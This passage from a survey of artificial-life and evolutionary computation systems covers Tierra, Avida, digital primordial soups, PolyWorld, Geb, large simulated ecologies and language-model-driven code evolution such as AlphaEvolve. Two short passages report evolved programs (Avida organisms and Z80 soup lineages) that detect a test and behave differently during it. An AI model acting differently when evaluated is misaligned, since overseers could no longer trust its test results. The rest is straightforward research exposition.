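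Channon and Damper showed that most of Tierra's ecology requires little mutation. One flipped bit produces the parasite. Another, in the ancestor's copy procedure, changes the template the program jumps to after it finishes copying, from 1011 to 1111. The program then returns to its beginning and measures itself again, whichever program called the procedure. A parasite that uses this procedure makes one copy of itself and then copies the host, so the host is both immune and a hyperparasite. Channon and Damper concluded that Tierra's ecology was more trivial than it first appeared. A larger program would need more and longer templates, and random changes would rarely turn one template into another.

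A rough calculation suggests that blind mutation is enough to produce the first parasite about when Ray first saw parasites. The ancestor has 400 bits, five per instruction. At Ray's error rates, about one copy in every 12 to 31 contains a flipped bit, so any particular bit flips once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies, or every 4 to 10 million steps. Random flips elsewhere in memory shorten the wait.

The hyperparasite that Ray describes, however, differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, so evolution did not take the shortest route, though some of the 19 changes may have had no effect. A short route explains why a type appeared, but not why it spread. The parasite spread because it was surrounded by hosts, and the hyperparasite spread because it was surrounded by parasites. Tierra has no rule about either type, so their fitness was endogenous. Ray says he designed nothing into the ancestor beyond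 the ability to copy itself. That seems right, but he also designed a world in which programs can find and run each other's code, and this created much of the potential for parasitism.

### Avida

Programs copy themselves in both Tierra and Avida. A Tierra program gains nothing by doing arithmetic, but Avida's designer can reward calculations with extra running time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used such rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how a complicated ability evolves. In a separate experiment, Avida organisms evolved to pass a test of Ofria's by not replicating during it.

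Their world had 3,600 cells with one organism in each. The hand-written ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 that did nothing. An organism could read in strings of 32 bits, combine them and output the result. If the output matched one of nine logic functions, the system multiplied the organism's running time by a set factor. Each function earned this reward only once in an organism's lifetime. NAND was the only logic operation built into the language, and the factor doubled with each additional NAND a function needed. It was 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree and needs at least five NANDs.

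An organism's fitness here has an exact form. Let $L$ be the length of its program, $c$ the number of steps it needs to produce a child, and $M$ the product of its rewards. The system gives it running time in proportion to $L \times M$, so it reproduces at a rate proportional to

$$w=\frac{L}{c}\times M.$$

A mutation that produces EQU but doubles the steps needed to make a child still raises fitness by a factor of 16. An organism that performs all nine functions has $M=2^{25}$, about 34 million times that of an organism that performs none.

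EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, although the second group produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues also removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. Some simpler functions therefore had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but no particular one was necessary.

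The team followed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. The step before EQU appeared had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism lost that ability.

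Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is a fair answer if the question is whether complex features can evolve. But the experiment doesn't show that self-replicators would find uses for logic on their own, because the researchers set the reward for each function in advance.

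### What kind of fitness Avida has

Avida's table of rewards is a fitness function in the ordinary sense, but its rewards are extra running time, which only an organism that can copy itself can turn into offspring. Lenski's team wrote a 19-instruction program that performs EQU but can't copy itself. A genetic algorithm that scored programs on EQU would rank it at the top, but its fitness in Avida is zero. An organism that performs no functions still reproduces until the offspring of faster neighbours replace it. Avida places each newborn at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, killing any occupant regardless of the rewards it has earned.

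Sims could have reversed the scores of his fighting creatures without changing anything in the fights. Changing the rewards in Avida changes how fast the organisms run, which is more like moving the food in a foraging world. Unlike food, the rewards can't be used up. Performing the logic operation EQU multiplies an organism's speed by 32, however many organisms perform it.

Fitness in Avida is endogenous, with a large designer-specified component. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned no reward.

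### Programs that build their own offspring

Avida's organisms copy themselves, but the designer sets the rates and kinds of copying error. In *autoconstructive evolution*, the programs also determine how their offspring differ from them. Spector and Robinson's *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* describes Pushpop, an early system of this kind, as evolving its own evolutionary mechanisms while it solves problems. Pushpop could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula $5x^2+x-2$ from examples.

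*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) presents a stronger system called AutoDoG. Its programs are written in Push, which keeps each type of data on a separate stack, so one run can produce both an answer to the problem and the genome of a child. The language includes instructions to copy, delete, duplicate or randomise genes. To produce a child, the system runs one parent with access to its own genome and a mate's. The parent might copy most of its own genome, take a stretch from its mate's and randomise a few genes. The child inherits these instructions for making children, perhaps altered.

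AutoDoG leaves the mutations to the programs, but it still chooses the parents by how well they solve the problem. For each choice, it starts with the entire population, takes the test cases in random order, and keeps only the programs that do best on each case in turn. Avida instead lets the programs copy themselves and imposes the mutations.

AutoDoG also limits the programs' control over variation, because a program with a reasonably good score that copies itself exactly would soon fill the population with identical descendants and stop evolution. The system runs each new program to produce several trial children, which must differ from the program and from each other, and must not all differ from the program by the same amount. If the program fails this test, the system tries a random one in its place, and if that fails too, it adds an empty genome. Spector and colleagues concede that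 a program can pass even if its descendants all vary their offspring in the same way.

A recipe for variation isn't scored directly. It spreads only if the children it produces often do well enough to become parents, which is also how robustness to mutation spreads in a genetic algorithm. The autoconstructive system AutoDoG solved a benchmark programming problem that involves replacing spaces in a text with line breaks. Spector and colleagues consider this problem harder than any that earlier autoconstructive systems had solved. They illustrate how the recipes evolved with single successful runs, call this evidence anecdotal, and don't know which of the new components were responsible for the success.

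### Replicators without an ancestor

Ray and Lenski's team both started with a working replicator, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes in *Computational Life*. Their "primordial soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joins randomly chosen programs in pairs and runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, which can read and overwrite any part of itself. It then splits the result in two and returns both halves to the soup. The system never scores, creates or deletes programs.

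At the start, programs have almost no fitness because none makes copies of itself. That changes when one happens to copy its own bytes over its partner's. If it does so whenever it comes first in a pair, and nothing damages it when it comes second, it turns its partner into a copy in half of its encounters on average. While such replicators are rare, their number grows by half in each epoch. Starting from one, they would make up more than half of the soup in about 30 epochs.

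In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since copies compress far better than random bytes. Replicators were rarely there from the beginning. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover in the first 128 epochs, whereas a single hand-written replicator took over 22% of soups in that time. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half the runs still ended in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

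Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) qualify that conclusion in *BFF*, which shares two authors with the earlier work. They detect replicators directly, by checking whether a program's copies still copy themselves after several rounds with random partners. This lets them measure when the first replicator appears, whether or not it spreads.

| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
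|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful data byte made more common | 94,000 |

The last two rows benefit from what people know about the language, so the comparison isn't entirely even. But the advantage survives a fairer test. When Knierim and colleagues mutated only one byte in 200 at a time, drawing from the last of these distributions, the first replicator took 1.9 million programs. Program interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators. (John Koza had already found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes.)

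Programs must interact for replicators to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from copying longer strings assembled from earlier copies, replicators still appeared but didn't take over the soup. Chance can produce the first replicator, but natural selection begins only when its copies displace other programs.

### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added calculation tasks to a soup of this kind in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in machine code for the Z80, a real processor. The grid has 32 separate niches, each with its own polynomial, from simple ones like $2n$ to cubics like $n^3+n^2+n$.

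Before a program can interact, the system tests it on three random inputs between 0 and 15. If all three answers are correct, the program's chance of interacting rises from 0.3 to as much as 1, minus a penalty for the steps it used. Its partner is usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it comes from anywhere in the population. The system joins the two programs, runs them and splits them. Answering correctly doesn't by itself copy a program, so one that solves its polynomial but can't replicate is eventually overwritten by one that can.

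Replicators and solutions both emerged reliably over a million epochs. The first replicators to dominate filled all 32 bytes of their programs with a chain of instructions that each copied two bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block. They needed only a few bytes for copying, so the rest of the program could evolve to do arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The LDIR replicators also withstood mutation better, so they replaced the earlier ones even without any tasks, though more slowly.

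Some lineages evolved to behave differently when tested. The system passes the input through a part of the processor that always holds zero during an interaction. Programs that checked this value could skip copying themselves during the test, where copying used up steps and the system discarded the copy anyway. Unlike Ofria's organisms, these programs didn't defeat the purpose of the test, because the penalty for using steps was meant to make programs efficient.

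Cicala and colleagues' system probably differs less from Avida than they suggest. They describe Avida as explicitly binding competence and reproduction together, but in both systems a correct answer gives a program more opportunity to run its own code, and a solver that can't copy itself gains nothing lasting. The clearer differences are that copying had to arise from random bytes in their system, and that their bonus is far smaller, at most a factor of 3.3 compared with 32 for EQU alone in Avida.

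To see what self-copying contributes, the researchers ran a version in which the system makes exact copies itself. They ran each version 2,000 times.

| Tasks | Solved with evolved copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | In most runs | In most runs |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% of runs | Over 96% |
| 4 cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Built-in copying left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic and made no errors. With evolved copying, populations reached a given solution by more varied routes, and the lineage that first reached it came from different niches in different populations. But built-in copying is the better choice for an engineer who only wants polynomials solved.

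### What the designer still fixes

In all five systems, people wrote the rules under which programs run, disappear and meet.

| System | Instruction set | Removal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | 32 instructions, with templates | The reaper, by age and errors | Programs can run each other's code but not overwrite it |
| Avida | 26 instructions | A newborn takes the cell, at random | Organisms compete for cells and running time |
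| AutoDoG | Push, with instructions for editing genomes | The next generation replaces the last | A parent can use its mate's genome |
| *Computational Life* | Ten instructions in the main version | Another program overwrites it | Random pairs run as one program |
| Cicala and colleagues | Z80 machine code | Another program overwrites it | Mostly neighbours, more often after a correct answer |

The instruction set can determine whether evolution starts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes, though a variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator. Replicators spread when the researchers planted one, but none arose from random bytes in billions of executions. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions in their soup, a different replicator emerged that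 copies one byte at a time in a loop. It took over consistently only when programs had tasks to solve, and much more slowly than LDIR replicators had.

Small changes to the other rules also had large effects. Ray could set how a program's running time depended on its length. Giving every program equal turns favoured short ones. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. In the Z80 soup, programs in completely separate niches solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. Drawing 5% of partners from the entire population let solutions to easier tasks spread into harder niches, but drawing 50% that way made solutions to the harder polynomials less likely to evolve.

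The two soups have no reaper and no step that deletes low-scoring programs. A program disappears when another program's code, its own code or a mutation overwrites it, so copying one program and removing another are usually the same event. To favour some programs over others, the designer has to change how often they interact or what can happen when they do. Cicala and colleagues made programs that gave correct answers more likely to interact.

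## Virtual worlds where survival and mating determine fitness

The programs in the soups copied themselves. In other artificial-life systems, each individual has a location and a neural network, and the simulator does the copying, but only if the agent finds food, stays alive or reaches a mate. Packard's foragers, which reproduced once their energy passed a threshold, were an early example. Later designers added predators, partners and much larger populations. Many found that the entire population could die, which doesn't happen in an ordinary genetic algorithm.

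### PolyWorld

PolyWorld is a flat simulated plain where food grows and organisms eat, mate and fight. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes runs from the early 1990s with more than 300 organisms. Each organism sees a single row of coloured pixels, drawn from its own position. A network of up to about 200 neurons uses this image, the organism's energy level and a random number to control seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening its view, and lighting up part of its body.

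Genes set an organism's size, strength, top speed, lifespan and mutation rate, along with the layout of its neural network. The strengths of individual connections start out random and change during life by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Children don't inherit what their parents have learned.

Everything an organism does uses energy. In each time step it loses

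$$E=s\Big(\sum_b k_b a_b+E_{\text{neural}}+E_0\Big),$$

where $s$ is its strength, $a_b$ is how active the neuron for behaviour $b$ is (from 0 to 1), $k_b$ is the price of that behaviour, $E_{\text{neural}}$ grows with the number of neurons and connections, and $E_0$ is a fixed drain. A strong organism therefore pays more for everything it does, including thinking. Large organisms can store more energy and do more damage in a fight, but use more energy to move.

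Each organism has two energy stores, and an attack drains only one, its health. When health reaches zero, the organism dies and becomes a piece of food that contains the energy in the other store. If an organism with 80 units in each store loses all its health in one attack, its carcass still holds 80 units for the attacker to eat. To mate, two organisms must overlap and both have their mating neurons active above a threshold. The child gets a mixture of their genes and a share of each parent's energy, and a gene determines the size of that share.

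In an early world whose edges wrapped around, the species that took over ran straight ahead at full speed with its eating and mating neurons always on. Food and partners were common enough for these "frenetic joggers" to bump into what they needed. Another recurring type, the "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions of the program, where a newborn's energy didn't come out of its parents' stores, so every birth added energy to the world. After Yaeger changed the program to take that energy from the parents, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners. Such species still evolved when he removed the food that corpses leave behind, so the main benefit of staying together was having mates nearby.

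The behaviors described so far do not require eyesight, but in some later runs, organisms sped up when they saw something, ran away or fought back when attacked, and slowed down on reaching food. In the latest run that Yaeger reports, some circled food while eating it and followed other organisms, occasionally in small swarms.

Yaeger identified these behaviours mostly by watching, and he kept changing the program between runs, so it is hard to tell what caused them. Channon and Damper suspected that learning during life might account for most of the results, and that organisms with randomly chosen network layouts might do just as well. Running PolyWorld with such organisms would test this.

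### PolyWorld's list of the fittest

PolyWorld has two rules that rely on a fitness function, although people often describe it as having none. The first applies when too few organisms feed and breed to keep the population above a set minimum. The program then adds a random organism, a child of two organisms from a list of the fittest so far, or, rarely, an exact copy of the fittest organism so far. It measures fitness with a formula that rewards eating, mating, living out the full lifespan, dying with energy in reserve and moving, with weights that the experimenter can adjust.

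Yaeger regarded this as a start-up phase in which PolyWorld runs as a genetic algorithm. Some populations sustained themselves from the beginning and never needed it. He counted runs in which the population never became self-sustaining as unsuccessful and left them out of his account of what evolved.

The second rule applies when the world is full. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, Griffith and Yaeger (2011) capped the population at 300 agents to limit computation. The cap alone would have blocked births and slowed evolution, so when two agents tried to mate in a full world, the program killed the agent that the formula ranked lowest and replaced it with the child.

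Using a formula to select which agents die when the world is full can be strong artificial selection. Suppose births in a full world are twice as frequent as deaths from hunger, age and attack. The program then has to cause the other half of the deaths, and it selects all of those agents by the formula. Griffith and Yaeger write that a self-sustaining population has no fitness function, but by their own description, a formula still determines which agents die when such a population reaches the cap.

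It is therefore hard to say what kind of selection produced their main result. They put food in two bands at opposite ends of the world. Ecological theory predicts an *ideal free distribution*, in which each patch has the same share of the foragers as of the food, because no forager could then do better by moving. The agents came close to this. With bands of equal size, the agents split 65 to 35 when the food was split 60 to 40, and they matched the food split exactly at 70 to 30 and 90 to 10. The agents were given no rule for choosing between the bands, although the main runs started with clones of a hand-designed ancestor that already moved towards food.

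Populations able to fill the world evolved within the first 5,000 of 10,000 time steps, so the program was probably culling agents for much of the remaining time. If the formula still rewarded eating, it would have favoured agents that moved to places with more food per agent, as hunger does.

### Geb

Alastair Channon designed Geb, a virtual world that does not rank its agents. Its principle, which Channon calls *biotic selection* in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, is that all selection results from what agents do to each other, and that evolved networks control what they do. Geb has no food, energy or old age.

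The world is a 20 by 20 grid whose opposite edges join up. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population cannot exceed 400. An agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, fight and kill the agent in front of it, or reproduce with that agent. The child appears on the square beyond the mate. If that square is occupied, the child kills and replaces the mate, unless the mate is fighting.

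Agents need to be able to kill, or the program would have to select which ones to remove when the world is full. They also need to be able to reproduce, or the program would have to supply new agents.

An agent's network receives signals only from the networks of other agents in the surrounding seven-by-seven area, so everything an agent can sense evolves along with the population. The genome, initially a single bit, encodes the rules by which the networks grow. The networks don't learn, because Channon and Damper wanted to avoid their own objection to PolyWorld.

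The first strategies to spread were trivial, such as doing everything at once, or always moving forward and killing. After ten to twenty thousand time steps, a dominant species emerged that behaved much the same way in every run. Its members turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. Their signals activated their neighbours' networks, so members of a group kept each other turning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly or spiral in faster than they turned. Members of the species also mated with a victim just before killing it, and the child usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way.

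The dominant species killed so many agents that there was always room for newcomers. Most of them soon died, but some "rebels" evolved that turned to face a member of the dominant species and held that direction while trying to kill and reproduce. One rebel that Channon examined detected the signals that the dominant agents used to keep each other spinning. It sensed mainly what was on its right and turned clockwise, the quickest way to face an enemy on that side. This is a clear case of endogenous fitness, because detecting those signals became useful only after a species that depended on them had evolved.

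It is less clear how completely the rebels took over. Later, the numbers of agents killing and reproducing changed, which suggests that a second species became dominant, but its networks were too complicated for Channon to understand. Geb was the first artificial system to pass a statistical test for open-ended evolution.

Lives in Geb were very short. One typical run lasted six million time steps and had more than 580 million births, or about 97 per step. With at most 400 agents alive at a time, the average lifespan can't have been much more than four steps.

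Such a small and violent population occasionally died out, so Channon set a minimum of 20 agents. Unlike PolyWorld's list, this minimum doesn't favour any agent over another, but when numbers stay near it, agents continue to reproduce with selection effectively random, and the population loses the adaptations it has built up. The population still effectively collapsed in two of twenty long runs. In a third run, a mutation spread that made agents turn and try to kill without ever moving forward or reproducing. When Channon introduced a few agents from any other run, they quickly replaced the mutants. He attributes all three failures to the size of the world, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

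### Predators, mates and meetings

Packard's foragers affected each other mainly by eating the same food. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, later built a world called Echo in which agents also fight and trade. An Echo agent reproduces once it has gathered enough resources to build a copy of its own genome, so agents with longer genomes must gather more. Genes for attack and defence determine which agent wins a fight. Yaeger reports that Holland observed this form of predation to be essential to the evolution of complex genomes.

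In Jeffrey Ventrella's simulations of swimming creatures, an individual must reach food to survive and a mate to reproduce, so efficient swimming helps with both. But the swimmers also choose mates by appearance or movement, which can favour bodies that swim badly. If an attractive swimmer mates three times in the time an efficient one mates twice, the attractive body can spread as long as it finds enough to eat, even though it wastes energy and would be rejected by a designer who scored the creatures on swimming.

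mEDEA, an algorithm that Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced in 2010, applies a similar idea to groups of robots. Genomes compete to control the robots, which neither die nor reproduce. Each robot runs the network that its current genome specifies and broadcasts that genome to other robots within a short range. After a fixed period, it replaces the genome with a mutated copy of one picked at random from those it has received. A robot that has received none waits until one arrives.

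The random choice ignores how well a robot has done, but genomes still differ in fitness. If robot $j$ has received $n_j$ different genomes, each of them has a chance of $1/n_j$ of taking it over. A genome's expected number of copies is therefore

$$w=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n_j},$$

where the sum covers all the robots it has reached. If every robot receives 20 genomes, a genome that reaches 30 robots can expect 1.5 copies, while one that reaches 10 can expect only half a copy. Genomes spread if they make robots meet many others. When robots have to recharge, a genome must also keep its robot running long enough to do so. The designer decides when robots change genomes and how they pick one, but not which behaviour brings them together.

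### JaxLife

Recent simulations run on graphics processors, which can update many neural networks at once. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used this speed to give agents more complicated surroundings, in runs of between 32 and 256 agents. Each agent eats energy from the ground and uses energy for every action. The amount used depends on the terrain, and an agent needs more energy as it ages. An agent with enough energy can reproduce alone, and its child gets a slightly altered copy of the parent's network.

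Agents can also send messages, alter the land and reprogram robots. The robots can take almost the same actions as the agents but use no energy and don't reproduce. Lu and colleagues proved that a suitable arrangement of robots could carry out any computation if the world were infinitely large. But they designed that arrangement by hand, and the evolved agents did nothing nearly as complicated.

In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began to travel along diagonal stripes of land that they had made more fertile, and the robots moved along the same stripes and helped to produce food. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the structure collapsed. With 256 agents, the population boomed and crashed sharply as it exhausted its main source of food. With only 32 agents, no meaningful patterns appeared.

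Lu and colleagues also report rudimentary communication, but the evidence is weak. They measured how strongly an agent's actions depended on the messages it received. This dependence grew over time in most settings but stayed near zero with 256 agents. An agent can react to a message that contains no useful information, so a better test would be whether agents do worse when messages are disabled. Lu and colleagues suggest such experiments as future work.

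If every agent dies, the program starts again with random networks. This avoids ranking agents but discards everything that has evolved. No population died out in the reported runs. Most runs stayed at the program's maximum number of agents, so this maximum and the food supply probably both restricted births.

### Sixty thousand agents

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world of more than a million squares with over 60,000 agents, each with its own network. Agents need water, energy and biomass, a substance whose total amount never changes. An agent can reproduce only when it has collected enough biomass to build a child. The child appears behind its parent with a mutated copy of the parent's network. Agents die of thirst, hunger, attacks or age, and what they were carrying falls to the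 ground.

In one set of runs, the world was a beach next to an ocean. The agents on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Now and then one of them wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. This gradually reduced the biomass available in the ocean for building new agents. In one world 256 squares wide, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

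The agents had thus created an opportunity as well as the danger, since any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would find a large store of biomass. Agents with a compass usually evolved to do this. Bejjani and colleagues call this behavior mining, and they counted it as evolved when the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each size of world four times with compass-equipped agents, for up to two million steps.

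| Width of the world in squares | Runs in which mining evolved | Runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 |

Without a compass, mining evolved in only one run, in the largest world, and every population in worlds up to 512 squares wide died out. A larger set of 192 runs confirmed the effect of world size. Mining appeared at about six times the rate in worlds 512 squares wide as in worlds 128 squares wide, and populations died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate.

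Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world does anything that many small ones can't. They compared 4 worlds 512 squares wide with 16 worlds 256 squares wide and 64 worlds 128 squares wide, so each group had the same total area. Mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out.

They conclude that size changes the ecology itself. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits. Suppose a region 128 squares wide has a 20% chance of producing a successful miner. A world 512 squares wide contains sixteen such regions, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%, and the miner's descendants can then spread to the rest. Sixteen separate worlds, each 128 squares wide, get the same number of chances, but a successful miner's descendants can't spread from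 one world to another.

In another set of runs, the world was all ocean and agents could attack. Agents that could see the squares around them formed larger populations than blind ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the world. Populations averaged about 1,090 with vision and 850 without it in worlds 128 squares wide, and about 63,000 and 23,000 in the largest worlds. In worlds 512 squares wide, agents with vision attacked about a third as often as blind ones but killed twice as many agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation, though they note that blind agents sometimes also reached high kill rates when many of them crowded together. The kill rate alone also doesn't show that attackers ate their victims.

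The program kept no list of the fittest agents. When a population died out, the run ended and the researchers recorded an extinction. In the largest worlds, the program appears to have had room for about twice the highest average population, so resources rather than a cap limited the number of agents.

The researchers still had to find settings under which agents could survive. A child's network differs from its parent's by random changes with a standard deviation of 0.03. Mining evolved in at least three of four runs when they set the standard deviation anywhere from 0.006 to about 0.08, but populations died out at 0.003 and at 0.3. Starting with 128 agents or with 8,192 made almost no difference, because populations soon settled at the number the resources could support.

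### How designers keep such worlds running

A larger world takes more computation, and many designers still use special rules to prevent collapse. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network, compete for squares on a grid. The energy a cell needs to stay alive rises steeply once the population passes 800, reaching 86 times the normal rate at 2,000. A species with three members or fewer gets extra energy and relief from hunger. A cell can't die in combat if its species has fewer than half as many members as its opponent's. During training, if one genetic cluster makes up more than half of the population, the program can force mutations on it.

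These rules give rare types an advantage however they behave, although none of the rules scores an agent's behaviour. The resulting diversity therefore can't show that the world would support several species without the rules.

Ge and Cheng's results also show that a designer's measure of success can differ from success in the world. They recorded a score based on how long a cell lived, how often it reproduced and how much energy it had. With the smaller of two network designs, cells that only evolved scored about 150,000, while cells that also learned during their lives scored about 300,000 or more. The researchers then froze the networks and let the cells compete for space. The cells that had only evolved won 11 of 15 comparisons, more than any other group. During training, they had lived less than half as long as the learners but formed larger populations. The ranking is uncertain, because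 cells that had only evolved won just 2 of 15 comparisons with the larger network, and each group had only three training runs.

Designers can also adjust the environment while a population evolves. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, the program continually changes how harsh the constraints are, to keep between 70% and 90% of its 512 agents viable. This doesn't favour any particular agent, but it shields the population from the full consequences of exhausting its surroundings. A companion paper on the same platform, *Genesis* (2026), presents this work as the first empirical study of completely removing the fitness function, but that claim overlooks at least Geb.

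When organisms evolve trivial strategies, designers usually change the world rather than the selection rule. Yaeger saw cannibals living on free energy, so he made parents give some of their own energy to their children. Sims similarly changed his measurements when his creatures evolved to fall over. Yaeger never chose which organisms should breed, but he kept adjusting the world and reported only the runs in which a population sustained itself.

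*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) automates that kind of adjustment. Its agents evolve by natural selection, breeding when they are old enough and have enough energy, without any ranking. But a genetic algorithm chose the settings of their world by artificial selection, using a score that favours worlds with many long-lived agents. It tested each candidate world with 32 separate runs.

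Each of these worlds also has a fixed list of actions. Agents have five in Geb, seven in PolyWorld and nine in the world built by Bejjani and colleagues. Evolution can combine these actions in new ways but can't add new ones. Channon and Damper called this a limit of their system and suggested that an agent's actions should eventually arise from a body that can evolve too.

Newer systems try to loosen this limit in different ways. JaxLife uses programmable robots, while *TerraLingua* (2026) uses language models as agents that gather energy, reproduce and die on a grid, and can leave written texts for others to read and build on. The models' weights stay fixed, so most of what accumulates is in the texts. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) simulate creatures as elastic chains in a thick fluid, where swimming depends on how a body bends. They built the simulator for populations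 large enough for open-ended evolution, but the swimmers they report came from neuroevolution and from quality-diversity search, the family that includes MAP-Elites.

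## Language models as sources of variation and as judges

Language models are the agents in *TerraLingua*, but evolutionary systems more often use them to write mutants, as in the Core War experiments. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data, for this work. Some systems also use such a model to help select which candidates to copy.

### Mutations that draw on what programmers have done

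Random changes to a program usually break it, and a repair that needs several changes at once almost never happens by chance. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced random mutation with a language model trained on people's edits to code. Code-sharing sites record each edit with a short message describing it, and the model had learned to predict the edit from the old file and the message. To mutate a program, the system gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

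The researchers compared the two kinds of mutation on a short function that adds four bits and returns 1 if the total is odd. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and one wrong divisor) and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five present it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The model, which had only 300 million weights, could fix all five in one edit.

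Random mutation has to find each correction independently. If it fixes a given bug once in 20 tries, it fixes five together once in 3.2 million. A programmer who notices one misnamed variable tends to correct the others too, and the language model had learned from such edits.

The second term of the Price equation measures how a trait changes from parents to offspring. When the trait is a program's quality, random mutation usually makes this term negative, so the population improves only if selection more than makes up for the loss. Edits from a good enough language model can make the term positive.

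A model's training also limits the edits it can make. Lehman and colleagues note that random mutation can in principle reach any program, while a model on its own is of little use for programs unlike those in its training data. Their main experiment suggests that evolution can help a model produce such programs. They used a model as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites, starting from one mediocre hand-written program for a simulated walking robot, a kind of program absent from the model's training data. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working examples. The researchers also trained the model further on successful edits, so that the variation operator could improve.

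### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the method to open problems in mathematics. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), evolves files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Larger models didn't help FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve does better with better models. AlphaEvolve also puts more information into its prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction in samples comes from the models alone.

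The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

1. The controller draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with an edit, in the form of passages to find and passages to put in their place.
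4. The controller applies the edit to the parent to make a child.
5. The user's evaluation code runs the child and scores it.
6. The database stores promising children with their scores. A rule based on MAP-Elites and on *islands*, which are subpopulations that evolve mostly apart, determines which programs come up again.

In one illustration, the parent is a program that trains an image classifier. The language model suggests that a larger network would learn more complex features but might need something to prevent overfitting. A single edit increases the number of network blocks from three to six and adds a penalty on large weights. Random mutation would be very unlikely to make both changes together.

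AlphaEvolve has fewer candidates to test, so it can test each one more thoroughly. Novikov and colleagues think using about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate is feasible. The evaluator can start with tests that need little computing and drop programs that fail them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The system evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes, rather than evolving a scheme directly. The evaluator rounded each number in a scheme to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it. Without that step, a program might have scored well with a scheme that was only approximately right. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%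 of the time.

Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reports that the system found a faster way to carry out one operation in training Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus sped up the training of its own source of variation, though engineers decided whether to use the improvement.

Other groups soon built similar systems. An open-source one, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

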